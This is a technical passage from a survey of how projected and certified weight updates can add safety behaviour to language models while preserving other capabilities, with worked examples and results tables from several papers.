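Steele also tested O-LoRA, which encourages the updates for different tasks to be orthogonal. Average forgetting on CIFAR-100 was 12.9 points, compared with 13.5 for ordinary LoRA, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steele suggests that the tasks were already separate enough for orthogonality to add little. However, O-LoRA barely changed the average angle, which stayed at about 60 degrees, so the experiment does not show how much forgetting fully orthogonal updates would have caused.

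The paper's main result is a formula in which forgetting rises as tasks become more separate, the opposite of what the algebra of interference predicts. Steele attributes this mismatch to the choice of tasks, since the more distinct ones may also have been easier to forget. The derivation does not explain the mismatch, because it substitutes a term that increases with the angle for one that decreases. On CIFAR-100, the simple correlation between separation and forgetting had the opposite sign from the formula. The measured angles are useful, but the formula is a poor guide to whether a safety edit will fit.

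### How much room there is in practice

Projected safety training has worked, which is the best reason for optimism. NSPO made Llama much safer even with its strictest threshold, so the approximate null space must have had enough room for that edit. But the original model already refused most harmful requests and may have needed only a small change. Teaching refusal to a model with no safety training, or removing knowledge that a model also uses for other tasks, could require a much larger one.

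The overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found is compatible with NSPO's success, because weak components can be enough if the update is large. But none of this evidence shows that a useful edit fits in the exact null space of a broad preservation set. Developers make room for edits by leaving weakly used directions unprotected, and the edits that most need those directions also have to move the weights furthest along them.

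## How well preserved examples represent a capability

Projection restricts a safety edit to directions that the preservation set hardly uses. How well this protects an ability such as arithmetic depends on how much arithmetic questions outside that set use those directions. We assume for now that later questions come from the same sources as the preserved ones, and that nobody changes the weights again after the edit.

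### The part that projection leaves exposed

Any new activation h has a part inside the preserved subspace and a remainder, Ph, called its uncovered component. A projected update D acts only on this component, as it does for a harmful request, so the change in the layer's output is limited:

‖Dh‖ ≤ ‖D‖ ‖Ph‖.

The change is small if either the edit or the uncovered component is small. Coverage figures can make the uncovered component look smaller than it is, because they are usually percentages of squared length. If the preserved subspace captures 99% of an activation's squared length, the uncovered component is a tenth as long as the activation. At 95%, it is more than a fifth as long.

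Later layers can enlarge the change. As with leakage, each edited layer passes on the error it receives and adds its own. Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026) show in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* that the nonlinear functions between layers multiply a small change by the function's local slope, which can remove some entries of the change and pass on others in full. Over 30 layers, stretching the change by 10% at each layer would make it about 17 times as large, while shrinking it by 10% at each layer would leave about 4% of it. A worst-case limit for a whole network has to multiply together the largest possible stretch at every layer, so it is usually too loose to be useful.

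### When projection does more harm

In the running example, the preserved subspace is the floor and the harmful request has the activation (1, 0, 0.2). To raise the output for this request by 1, the projected edit adds 5 to the third weight. The smallest unprojected edit adds (0.96, 0, 0.19) to the row.

Suppose a user sends a harmless request that nobody recorded, with the activation (0, 1, 0.1). The projected edit changes its output by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, half as much as the intended change to the harmful request. The unprojected edit changes it by 0.19 × 0.1, or about 0.019. Projection makes this side effect 26 times as large, even though more than 99% of the harmless activation's squared length lies in the preserved subspace.

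Projection would have helped a different harmless request. For (1, 0, 0.1), the unprojected edit changes the output by 0.98 and the projected edit by 0.5. In general, if s is the harmful activation and the edit raises its output by r, the two side effects on h are

r(s · h)/‖s‖² without projection, and r(Ps · Ph)/‖Ps‖² with it.

Projection removes any side effect from the part of h inside the preserved subspace. But it also divides by ‖Ps‖² instead of ‖s‖², which magnifies whatever the two requests share outside that subspace. For a harmless activation (x, 0, 0.1) with positive x, the edit does more harm with projection than without it if x is below 0.5, and less if x is above 0.5.

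A projected edit can therefore be worse than an ordinary one on inputs outside the preservation set, even when it is perfect on inputs inside it. This could partly explain why *AlphaEdit* damaged facts about neighbouring subjects, although MEMIT, which doesn't project, damaged them more. A direct test would be to train one model with projection and one without until both refuse equally often, then compare them on tasks far from the preserved examples.

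### Why rare skills disappear

Adding examples of a skill to the preservation set does not guarantee that the projector protects it. Suppose one recorded token in 1,000 comes from chess notation, and every activation has a squared length, or energy, of 100. On chess tokens, 20 of that energy lies in a direction that is absent from all other text. That direction then holds only 0.02% of the total energy. Saha and colleagues keep the fewest directions that reach a chosen share of the energy, so even a threshold of 99% could leave out the chess direction. The uncovered component would then be 45% as long as the activation on chess tokens.

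Recording ten times as much text in the same proportions would not help, because the chess direction's share of the average stays the same. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about knowledge editing. Wikipedia contains so little code and mathematics that the directions these skills use get almost no weight in the average, whatever the sample size. If the developer instead sums the activations' energy and applies a fixed cut-off, every extra chess token raises the direction's eigenvalue, so the direction eventually crosses the cut-off.

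A more direct solution is to set the threshold separately for each skill, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do for image categories in *Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning*. They argue that when a task mixes very different categories, such as men and the sea, computing directions from all the images together can miss some that are important for one category. Their method finds the main directions for each category and adds them to the protected set. The next table gives their results on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

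| Method | Final accuracy | Change on earlier tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 58.32% | −22.96 |
| GPM, directions from whole tasks | 72.25% | +0.17 |
| Directions from each category | 69.19% | −0.08 |
| The same, merging similar categories | 72.61% | −1.64 |
| The same, with an extra training objective | 74.26% | −0.37 |

Protecting each category separately almost eliminated forgetting, but so did GPM, and the network learned new tasks better with GPM. This is probably because separate thresholds protect more directions and leave less room for learning. Most of the full method's two-point advantage over GPM comes from the extra objective, which trains the network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same. The original concern was that GPM might forget some categories while improving on others, but Chen and colleagues measured forgetting only by task, so we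 can't tell from these figures whether that happened.

Using more samples to find the directions did not steadily reduce forgetting. Under the full method, forgetting was 1.10 points with 20 samples, 0.37 with 125 and 1.74 with 200.

Preserved examples that cover very different skills also leave less room for the safety edit. After Saha and colleagues trained a network on five unrelated image datasets, GPM had protected 78% of the available space.

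### Measuring coverage

A developer can check coverage before making an edit:

1. Collect texts that use the ability and keep them out of the preservation set.
2. Run the prompts and answers through the original model and record the activations at every token and every layer to be edited.
3. For each activation, compute ‖Ph‖²/‖h‖², the share of its squared length that is uncovered.
4. Report the average and the worst 1% of tokens for each skill and layer.

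The texts have to be new because the method guarantees that the preserved examples look well covered. If a developer records 100 tokens at a layer with 4,096 inputs and protects every direction they span, those tokens are fully covered, but most other text may not be.

After the edit, the developer can compute the covariance from the new texts and use the trace formula for leakage to find the actual change at each layer. Kim and colleagues use the same formula to estimate how much an update will make a model forget, but with the texts chosen for protection. A random sample of new texts can also support a statistical limit on the average damage, though not on the worst case.

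A projected edit could damage a capability even when coverage scores are high. Suppose the preserved examples cover the first two entries of an activation but not the third. The activations (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) then both have 99% of their squared length covered, but they differ only in the uncovered entry. If they come from two questions with opposite answers, the edit could change the part the model uses to tell them apart. Measuring coverage for the differences between activations as well would help detect this problem, especially for pairs of similar questions with different answers.

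### NSPO's preservation data

Niu and colleagues tested different preservation sets in NSPO, the reinforcement learning method that had made Llama and Qwen much safer with little average loss of ability. They built projectors for Qwen from everyday instructions (which they call common sense), mathematics, code or a mixture of all three. The averages below cover six safety benchmarks and seven general ones.

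| Preserved examples | Harmful responses, average | General score, average | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.3% | 58.87 | 94.35 | 81.65 | 24.07 |
| Everyday instructions | 5.4% | 59.33 | 93.73 | 83.40 | 24.05 |
| Mathematics | 4.9% | 59.33 | 94.22 | 82.94 | 24.45 |
| Code | 4.4% | 59.17 | 92.36 | 83.17 | 24.37 |
| Mixture | 4.5% | 59.34 | 94.41 | 83.09 | 23.88 |

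The researchers conclude that a mixture of examples preserves general ability best on both Llama and Qwen. On Qwen, the mixture beats mathematics or everyday instructions alone by only 0.01 points.

The experiment gives no sign that matching the preserved examples to a skill protects that skill better. The mathematics benchmark, GSM8K, had the lowest of its four scores when the preserved examples were mathematics. The coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, had its highest score with mathematics too, but these differences are small enough to be noise. All three kinds of text may use the same main directions, so that protecting those is enough, or the safety training may have been too mild to damage much in any direction. Testing a projector that protects the same number of random directions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

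They also varied the number of examples in the mixture.

| Preserved examples | Harmful responses, average | General score, average |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.1% | 58.77 |
| 1,024 | 4.9% | 59.34 |
| 1,536 | 4.8% | 59.41 |
| 2,048 | 4.5% | 59.22 |

Niu and colleagues report that using more examples preserved more general ability but reduced safety somewhat, because a larger sample leaves a smaller null space. The Qwen results match this pattern between 512 and 1,024 examples. Beyond that, general ability levelled off and safety improved slightly.

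The safety differences may also be noise. The row for 1,024 examples matches the scores of the mixture in the first table on all seven general benchmarks, so the two rows probably describe the same trained model. Yet their average rates of harmful responses are 4.9% and 4.5%. If they are the same model, scoring it twice produced a difference of 0.4 percentage points, nearly half the range of rates in the second table.

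### Benchmarks that share a source with the preserved examples

NSPO's main results could be inflated if the benchmarks resemble the preserved examples. The mathematics examples come from GSM8K, which is also one of the seven general benchmarks. The everyday instructions come from AlpacaFarm, whose evaluation set is the basis of AlpacaEval. The code examples come from a collection of LeetCode problems, and LiveCodeBench also takes some of its problems from LeetCode. MMLU, SuperGPQA, MATH and OlympiadBench don't share a source with any of the preserved examples.

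| Change after NSPO, in points | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | −2.92 | −0.02 |
| GSM8K | +0.98 | +0.31 |
| LiveCodeBench | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Average of the other four | −0.50 | +0.36 |

NSPO preserved scores about as well on the four independent benchmarks as on the three related ones, so the shared sources don't seem to explain its good results. Llama's scores fell on all four independent benchmarks, by between 0.15 and 0.71 points, but the largest loss of all was on AlpacaEval, one of the related benchmarks. The independent benchmarks test exam knowledge and competition mathematics, so they don't measure how well the preserved examples cover translation, long documents or conversations with several turns.

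### Which examples to preserve

Sun and colleagues found that the choice of reference examples affected at least one skill in their gradient projection experiments. They trained Qwen with direct preference optimisation and protected the average loss on helpfulness examples, truthfulness examples or both.

| Protected gradients | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57% | 63.22 |
| Helpfulness | 1.94% | 62.48 |
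| Truthfulness | 3.17% | 61.74 |
| One average over both | 3.28% | 61.00 |
| Both, separately | 3.35% | 63.40 |

The truthfulness examples helped SimpleQA scores, which measure accuracy on short factual questions, much more than the helpfulness examples did. Protecting the two gradients separately gave an IFEval score 2.4 points higher than averaging them, possibly because the average hid opposing changes. However, this difference is weak evidence, because IFEval scores varied by about three points with no clear pattern when Sun and colleagues used 50, 100, 150 or 200 reference examples.

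Kim and colleagues compared sources of preserved text while fine-tuning a small Qwen model (1.7 billion parameters) on mathematics. Their method weakens updates in directions that would disturb the preserved text but does not block them completely. The model averaged 36.28 on nine tests of other abilities when the preserved text was factual questions from NQ Open, and 36.54 when it was text written by a larger Qwen model. The whole improvement comes from GPQA, a science test on which the difference amounts to five questions. With text that the small model wrote itself, the average was 35.98, slightly worse than with NQ Open.

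The source of the preserved examples mattered more when the protection was weaker. In a test on Llama 2 7B, the model protected with NQ Open questions kept its score on NQ Open but got worse on two other sets of factual questions. Protection based on model-generated text preserved performance on all three sets more evenly.

The largest differences come from knowledge editing. Kwon and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 factual edits to OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, with three different preservation sets.

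| Preserved text | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual Wikipedia sample | 52.7% | 14.0% | 35.2% |
| Wikipedia pages from Dolma, a training dataset | 55.0% | 23.2% | 37.8% |
| OLMo 2's pretraining mixture | 55.2% | 23.8% | 48.5% |

Using the full pretraining mixture protected mathematics much better than using either Wikipedia sample. The mixture is harder to credit for the improvement in programming, because switching to a different Wikipedia sample had almost the same effect. The second and third HumanEval scores differ by one problem.

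Most developers who edit an open model don't have its training data. Kwon and colleagues therefore have the model write its own preservation set, which takes about two hours. If it starts from nothing, it tends to write chatbot replies that begin with phrases like "Certainly!". Starting each text with one random token makes the set more varied. With the random start, OLMo 2 kept more of its general ability after 2,000 to 5,000 edits but slightly less after 1,000.

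They also tested this with *AlphaEdit*, which does use projection. After 20,000 edits, Qwen3 8B answered 79.9% of GSM8K questions correctly with the self-written preservation set and 10.9% with the Wikipedia set. General knowledge stayed near its original level even with the Wikipedia set, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the collapse in mathematics. The researchers note that the model might have lost its ability to reason or only the step-by-step format that the test expects.

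Better coverage is the natural explanation, but the new text could also have made the protection stricter by pushing more directions above *AlphaEdit*'s threshold. Stricter protection would normally make the edits harder to learn, but Kwon and colleagues found that the model learned them about as well as before. Comparing projectors with the same number of protected directions would show which explanation is right.

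These results are compatible with NSPO's. An edit's effect on a new input depends on both the size of the edit and how much of the input the preserved examples leave uncovered, so poor coverage does little harm if the edit is small. Twenty thousand factual edits probably changed the model much more in the unprotected directions than NSPO's safety training did. NSPO's stable scores therefore do not establish that 1,000 examples cover general ability well enough for a larger edit.

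The length, format and language of the preserved text may matter as well as its topic. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) found that all three properties of the sample texts affected which abilities survived when Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were compressed.

Text that the model writes itself has gaps too. Kwon and colleagues warn that a model may rarely produce examples of specialised skills if its training has made its writing very uniform. Some abilities also depend on material that users supply, such as a long contract to summarise or a program to debug, and a model that starts from one random token will seldom write anything like that.

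## What changes when inputs or weights shift after the edit

After a developer releases an edited model, users enter other kinds of text, the model's own output becomes part of its input, and developers often train the model again. Each of these can change the activations that reach an edited layer, so a good coverage score measured before release may no longer apply.

### New kinds of input

Suppose a developer builds the projector from English instructions, mathematics and code. Users may then write in Urdu, paste in a 200-page contract or connect the model to a tool that returns error logs. The size of the edit and the uncovered component still limit the change at each layer, but the developer can't know how large the uncovered component is for these inputs without measuring it. In long documents, small errors in thousands of keys and values can also add up, because attention combines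 information from all the earlier tokens. Activations recorded from short texts may not resemble those at the 50,000th token.

Some users also search for unusual inputs. In the running example, the projected edit adds 5 to the third weight. This changes the output by only 0.05 on a harmless request whose third entry is 0.01, but by 10 on a prompt built to raise that entry to 2. A random sample of ordinary requests gives little information about such prompts.

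The most relevant measurements come from *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), in which Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues translated the same Wikipedia text into several languages and computed the activation covariance for each. The directions least active on English text were more than 75 degrees away from those least active on Hindi and Urdu text in Llama 3.1 8B, and more than 70 degrees away in Gemma 3 4B. A direction that looks unused in English may therefore be active in Hindi.

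These angles do not show how much an edit built from English text would affect Hindi. Llama's activations have 14,336 entries, and two small sets of directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular even when chosen at random. A more direct test would apply an English projector to Hindi activations and measure the share of them it does not cover.

Verma and colleagues also used *AlphaEdit* to change facts in English and then asked about them in other languages. The model ranked the new answer above the old one for 97.0% of the facts in English and 89.6% in German, but only 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. The experiment measured how well the edits carried over to other languages and didn't test whether they damaged other abilities. It didn't include safety edits either, but the researchers warn that a safety correction may work in one language and fail in another.

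Few researchers have tested projected edits on languages or subjects that the preservation set leaves out, and no one seems to have published such a test of a projected safety edit across languages. Liang and colleagues tested their safety edit in eight languages, but they had translated their harmless examples into the same eight. Their results suggest that those examples matter, because leaving out what they call the utility anchor lowered a small Llama model's score on multilingual school mathematics from 18.4% to 11.0%.

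Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, addressed the question more directly. They edited 400 facts in each of six languages, recomputing the projector as they went, and then tested the model on tasks such as recognising paraphrases and finding names in a text. These tasks differed in kind from the Wikipedia facts that supplied the preserved activations. Models edited with their method, LangEdit, scored up to 5.65 points higher than models edited with earlier methods. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the original model's ability survived.

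The clearest test on unfamiliar subjects used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models*, Jo and Kim (2025) trained CLIP on 11 image datasets in sequence and restricted each update to directions in which the current weights are weak. They also measured accuracy on datasets the model had not yet trained on. Averaged over ten datasets, accuracy was 69.4% for the original model, 68.1% with restricted updates, and 61.3% with ordinary LoRA. The restriction preserved most of the accuracy on unfamiliar images, but accuracy still fell from 71.0% to 65.3% on flowers and from 89.0% to 84.9% on pets. Part of the advantage over LoRA may come from training fewer parameters, 1.5 million instead of 15.7 million.

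### When the model reads its own text

Once an edit changes one token of an answer, the model generates the rest from text that may be outside the preservation set. Even a small chance of such a change per token adds up quickly over a long answer. If the edit changes each token with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, about 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one change (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The figure is about 10% for 100-token answers and over 99.9% for 10,000-token answers. Keeping it to 5% for 1,000-token answers would require a probability of about 0.005% per token.

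Real changes tend to happen where two tokens are nearly tied, so they are not independent. If all the changes fell in a tenth of the answers, at 1% per token, the average rate would still be 0.1% per token, but only about 10% of answers would differ. Many differences are also harmless, such as a synonym or a reordered list. If one in 20 changed answers became wrong, changing 63% of answers would make about 3% of all answers wrong.

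An exact projection keeps the model's outputs unchanged at every token of an answer that the developer has recorded in full. But chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the next user to ask the same question may get an answer that departs from the recorded one after a few words, and the guarantee doesn't necessarily cover that answer.

Changes in input matter even more when a model acts as an agent. If an edit changes a file name or a search query, the tool returns something different, and the model then works with material the original would not have seen. A developer can test for this by having the edited model complete whole tasks and scoring the results. Measuring the uncovered component on the edited model's own text would also show whether that text drifts away from the preservation set as answers get longer.

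### When later training moves earlier layers

Niu and colleagues derive their guarantee for the original model's weights and the activations recorded from them. Later training can change both.

Suppose a preserved input reaches a network's second layer as (1, 0). A projected safety edit changes one row of that layer's weights from (2, 1) to (2, 6), which leaves the output at 2. Another developer then fine-tunes the first layer without projection, and the same input now reaches the second layer as (1, 0.1). The output is now 2.6, whereas it would have been 2.1 with the original row. The safety edit originally had no effect on this input, but it now adds 0.5 to the output.

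The guarantee holds through later training if developers project every update away from the same preserved subspaces, because the induction over training steps also covers those updates. A single unprojected update voids the guarantee, since it can change a preserved output directly or alter the activations that later layers receive. People who fine-tune an open model may not have the projector.

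Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, measured how far activations move during unconstrained training. They trained a small image classifier on ten groups of CIFAR-100 categories in sequence. After the first group, they recorded the 100 main directions of the classifier's final activations. Those directions held 93.6% of the activations' energy then, but only 56.9% after the tenth group. If a projector had been built from those directions, the part of a typical activation it missed would have grown from about a quarter of the activation's length to about two-thirds.

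The drift was greater in deeper layers. On a similarity measure where 1 means no change, the first stage of the network ended at 0.67 and the last at 0.49. One would expect this if each layer inherits changes from earlier layers, and it suggests that projectors for deep layers go out of date sooner.

A network can keep the information in its activations even when they move. Accuracy on the first group of images fell from 77.0% to 9.4%, but it averaged about 70% over the sequence when the researchers retrained only the final classifier. The old classifier no longer matched the new activations, and an old projector would have the same problem. A large pretrained language model may drift much less than this small network, which learned each group over 50 passes through the data.

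There is also evidence that a language model's weights can change a lot even when every edit uses projection. *AlphaEdit* keeps the same projector throughout a series of edits. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), Llama 3 underwent 10,000 such edits. The similarity between the dominant directions of its weights and the original ones fell below 0.3 as its general language ability collapsed. This does not establish that either decline caused the other.

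### Subspace tuning

*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) proposes Subspace Tuning (SST), which avoids outdated activations by building its projector from the weights instead. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks the pairs by how strongly the layer responds to them. SST protects the top 99% of pairs by removing any part of an update that acts on a protected input direction or changes the output along a protected output direction. In a square matrix with 4,096 inputs, this leaves 41 free directions on each side, so training can adjust only 1,681 independent numbers instead of 16.8 million.

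SST projects the step after the optimiser has computed it. In a small test, projecting the gradient before Adam instead left 69% of the final weight change in protected directions, which confirms that Adam's rescaling can undo much of a projection.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine, and the table shows averages across the four experiments. The score for other abilities is the mean of five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. A refresh recomputes the protected directions from the current weights.

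| Training | New subject | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| SST, no refresh | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| SST, refresh every 100 steps | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| SST, refresh every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

SST without a refresh performed as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the new subjects and kept nearly all of the model's other abilities. This result is empirical, and the edits were not safety edits. SST still allows changes along directions to which a layer responds only weakly, and a capability may depend on those directions.

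Chavan and colleagues also compared protected fractions of 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% on the finance data, without refreshing the projector. Other abilities improved with each increase. Finance accuracy also rose as the protected fraction increased to 90%, then fell at 99%. The rise is surprising because stricter protection leaves fewer directions for learning the new task. The researchers propose that training with an outdated projection can disrupt general behavior, for example by making responses collapse in length, which also interferes with the new task.

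This explanation is plausible because, if SST protects only 10% of the directions, the rest of the matrix can change until other directions dominate, and the projector then protects directions that matter less. But the experiment varied the amount of protection, not the age of the projector, so weak protection alone could have caused the disruption. Repeating the 10% run with regular refreshes would help show whether the projector's age also mattered.

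The researchers also trained a model on finance, pathology and science in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, learning finance lowered accuracy on pathology by 28 points and on science by 18, and the later stages lowered accuracy on finance by 9. With SST at every stage, accuracy on all three stayed much closer to the levels reached in training. A projected safety edit followed by someone else's ordinary fine-tuning would combine the two methods, and the large losses occurred in the ordinary stages.

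### Refreshing the projector

The usual way to update an outdated projector is to run the preservation set through the current model and recompute the projector from the new activations. OGPSA's periodic refresh does something similar with loss gradients.

Adding new activations to an old set does not update the old ones. *EvoEdit* extends its projector after every edit and proves that, if the method discards no directions, the projector covers all the original and newly edited activations. But it keeps the original activations as first recorded, so it doesn't correct for changes that edits in one layer cause in the next. The "null-space drift" it measures comes from edits missing from *AlphaEdit*'s fixed projector, not from activations that have moved.

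A refresh preserves what the model does now, including any damage already done. In the two-layer example, the preserved input originally gave 2 and now gives 2.6. A new projector built from the activation (1, 0.1) would stop later edits from changing the 2.6, even to restore the original 2. If each round of training and refreshing lost 1% of the remaining ability, 20 rounds would lose about 18%, even though no single round exceeded a 1% limit.

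In the SST results, refreshing every 10 steps lowered the average for other abilities from 79.6 to 74.9, although it also raised accuracy on the new subjects. Chavan and colleagues explain that a direction protected at the start can lose part of its protection after a refresh, so the method no longer protects one fixed version of the model. The difference between refreshing every 100 steps and never refreshing is too small to interpret. The paper's science scores for these two settings are identical on all five benchmarks in one table but differ in another.

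Jo and Kim also recompute their projector before each new task, and they prove a limit on the total overlap between each update and the weights that precede it. They describe this as a local stability condition, not a guarantee about the model's outputs. An update can have no overlap with the weights and still change an output by a large amount. For example, the update (0, 100) has zero overlap with a row of weights (1, 0), but it raises the output for the input (1, 0.1) from 1 to 11.

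To detect damage that builds up across refreshes, a developer has to keep a fixed reference, such as the original model or its outputs on a broad set of tests. Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline.

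## Guarantees from certified weight regions, sampling and gated edits

Projection restricts the direction of a weight change. A developer can also limit how far each weight moves, compare the old and new models on a random sample of inputs, or leave the weights unchanged and treat only certain requests differently. Each of these three approaches can support a proof without a null space.

### Certified regions of weights

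Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues guarantee average performance instead of identical outputs. They look for a region around the model's current weights in which every point meets a target, such as 90% accuracy on an earlier task. Any training method can then propose an update, and they move the resulting weights to the nearest point in the region. The guarantee holds for any training data or algorithm because the final weights are always inside the certified region.

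The region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. To check a box, the researchers use interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest outputs that any weights in the box could give. Suppose a row of weights is (1, 0, 2), the activation is (2, 1, 0) and each weight may move by up to 0.1. The output is currently 2 and can change by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 0.3, so it stays between 1.7 and 2.3. If the model answers yes when the output is positive, no update that stays in the box can change that answer.

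In a deeper network, each layer passes a range instead of a number to the next, through to the final output. An example counts as correct only if the lowest possible score for the right answer exceeds the highest possible score for every wrong one. Checking a box of weights this way takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally.

A larger box leaves more room for later training, so the researchers search for the largest one that meets the target. Their primal-dual search alternates between resizing the box and adjusting a penalty for missing the target. Accuracy has no useful gradient because each answer is either right or wrong, so the search uses the probability of the correct answer instead. The final certificate uses accuracy.

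The certificate also needs a correction for the limited number of test examples. To promise an error rate of at most δ with confidence 1 − β, the worst-case error rate on N examples must be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires a certified accuracy of 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000 examples, 91.2% is enough.

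This formula assumes that the examples were not used to choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for a held-out set, but their printed algorithm searches for the box on the model's training data. They also save several boxes during each search and choose among them later. Their MNIST settings would produce ten boxes, and certifying all ten at once would raise the correction for 1,000 examples from 3.9 to 5.1 points.

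### Tests of certified regions

In these experiments, the researchers certified only small networks or small parts of larger ones. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they split into five pairs, they used a network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. For CIFAR-10, they started with ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million weights, but updated and certified only its final classifier. The language tests used fixed embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text, from models by OpenAI, Voyage and others. The researchers trained and certified a single linear layer on top of these to detect hate speech or judge sentiment in several languages, so they did not certify the weights inside any language model.

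Accuracy was generally competitive with that of continual learning methods that offer no guarantee. The researchers plot the certified and measured accuracies but don't give them in a table. In one CIFAR-10 setting, measured accuracy was consistently higher than that of the other methods, but the certified minimum was lower than their measured accuracy.

A certified box can protect what a network has already learned but restrict its weights too much for it to learn a new task. On MNIST, after the network had learned one pair of digits, training inside an ordinary certified box gave only 20% accuracy on the next task. Using some data from that task to decide which weights to leave free raised accuracy to 73%, though the result varied a lot between runs. Developers planning a safety edit usually have the safety examples in advance, so this version may suit safety edits better.

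Scaling the method to a whole language model would be much harder, because the intervals have to cover the case where every weight moves in the worst direction at once. If a row has 4,096 weights, each activation has size 1 and each weight may move by 0.001, the interval has to allow the output to change by up to 4.1. Weight changes of that size with random signs would typically shift the output by only about 0.06.

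Interval arithmetic also doesn't account for relationships between numbers. If a value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, subtracting it from itself gives 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. *BARRIER* (2026), which uses intervals to limit the side effects of unlearning, calls the growth of such errors over repeated steps the wrapping effect. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and that the early layers of a deep network may become effectively frozen.

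### SafeAdapt

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the same kind of box to keep a reinforcement learning agent safe while it learns a new task. The agent moves around a small grid and must avoid holes in a frozen lake or, in another game, poisoned apples. The developer supplies a rule that identifies unsafe moves. SafeAdapt lists every situation in which at least one move is unsafe, then finds a box of weights for which the agent's preferred move in each of those situations is safe.

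The check relies on the fact that if a situation has M safe moves with a total probability above M/(1 + M), the most likely safe move must be more likely than any unsafe one. For example, if two safe moves have a total probability above 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe moves together have less than 1/3. Since the check covers every dangerous situation, the guarantee has no sampling error and does not depend on how often the agent encounters each one.

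On a 4 × 4 lake, the agent still had a safe route on the old layout in only 10% of runs after ordinary retraining for a new layout. With SafeAdapt, it had a safe route on the old layout in every run and still always reached the goal on the new one. On an 8 × 8 lake, the agent reached the new goal in 88% of runs with SafeAdapt, compared with 100% with ordinary retraining.

SafeAdapt protects safety during later training, rather than capabilities during a safety edit, and its proof covers only the property the developer specifies. In the apple game, the agent still preferred a safe move in every situation, but its reward on the original task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary retraining.

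The method also requires a complete list of dangerous situations and an agent that always takes its most probable action. A chatbot has too many possible prompts to list and usually picks its words by random sampling. Anisimov and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units and left infinite sets of situations to future work.

### Updates inside a 4-bit file

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning* (a different team from the one behind BetaEdit), get their box from rounding. Developers often release models in a 4-bit format, which stores each weight as one of 16 levels and multiplies it by a scale shared by a block of weights. Suppose neighbouring levels correspond to weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Any value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so a developer can move that weight to 0.34 and still recover the stored code. The researchers call this range the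 weight's cell, and they write the updated weight as

ŵ + M tanh(z),

where ŵ is the stored value, M is slightly less than the distance to the nearer edge of the cell, and training determines z. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push the weight out of its cell.

Liu and colleagues set out their argument as a chain of eight links and prove only one of them, that training keeps the weights inside their cells. Six links rest on measurements:

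- The cells contain working models other than the released one.
- Rounding returns the original codes in practice, under a condition that developers can check in advance.
- The cells have room for new facts.
- The model can use those facts and not just recite them.
- Developers can roughly estimate how much will fit.
- Rounding the updated model to create a new file makes room for more.

The last link, whether developers can repeat this cycle indefinitely, is still an open question. Even the proved link holds only if the weights are stored precisely enough. In each of two long sequences of updates, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell.

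The guarantee covers the released file, not the model's behavior. Liu and colleagues say they do not claim that the original model's validation carries over to the updated one. In one test, every weight was inside its cell, but the model had stopped working, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of 2.1 million. Over one cycle of six successful updates, the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell by 13.7 points.

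Removing the update restores the released model bit for bit, so a developer could undo a safety edit that turned out to damage something. However, the updates in these experiments added facts and did not change safety behavior. The method also works on large models. In a 27-billion-parameter model, all 24 billion weights the researchers checked rounded back to the stored codes.

### Testing a random sample

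A developer can also run n random inputs through the original and edited models and compare the outputs. If the edit changes a fraction p of outputs, the probability of seeing no changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p, which gives about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. After 3,000 tests with no changes, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the edit changes fewer than about 0.1% of outputs.

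The calculation works for any kind of edit and requires no knowledge of the model's layers. But the inputs must be independent random draws from the distribution the developer wants to cover, and the developer must not have used them to build or select the edit. The limit also applies only to the average across requests, which can hide damage to rarer skills. If 2% of requests need long division, 3,000 tests include about 60 such requests, so the limit for long division alone is 5%.

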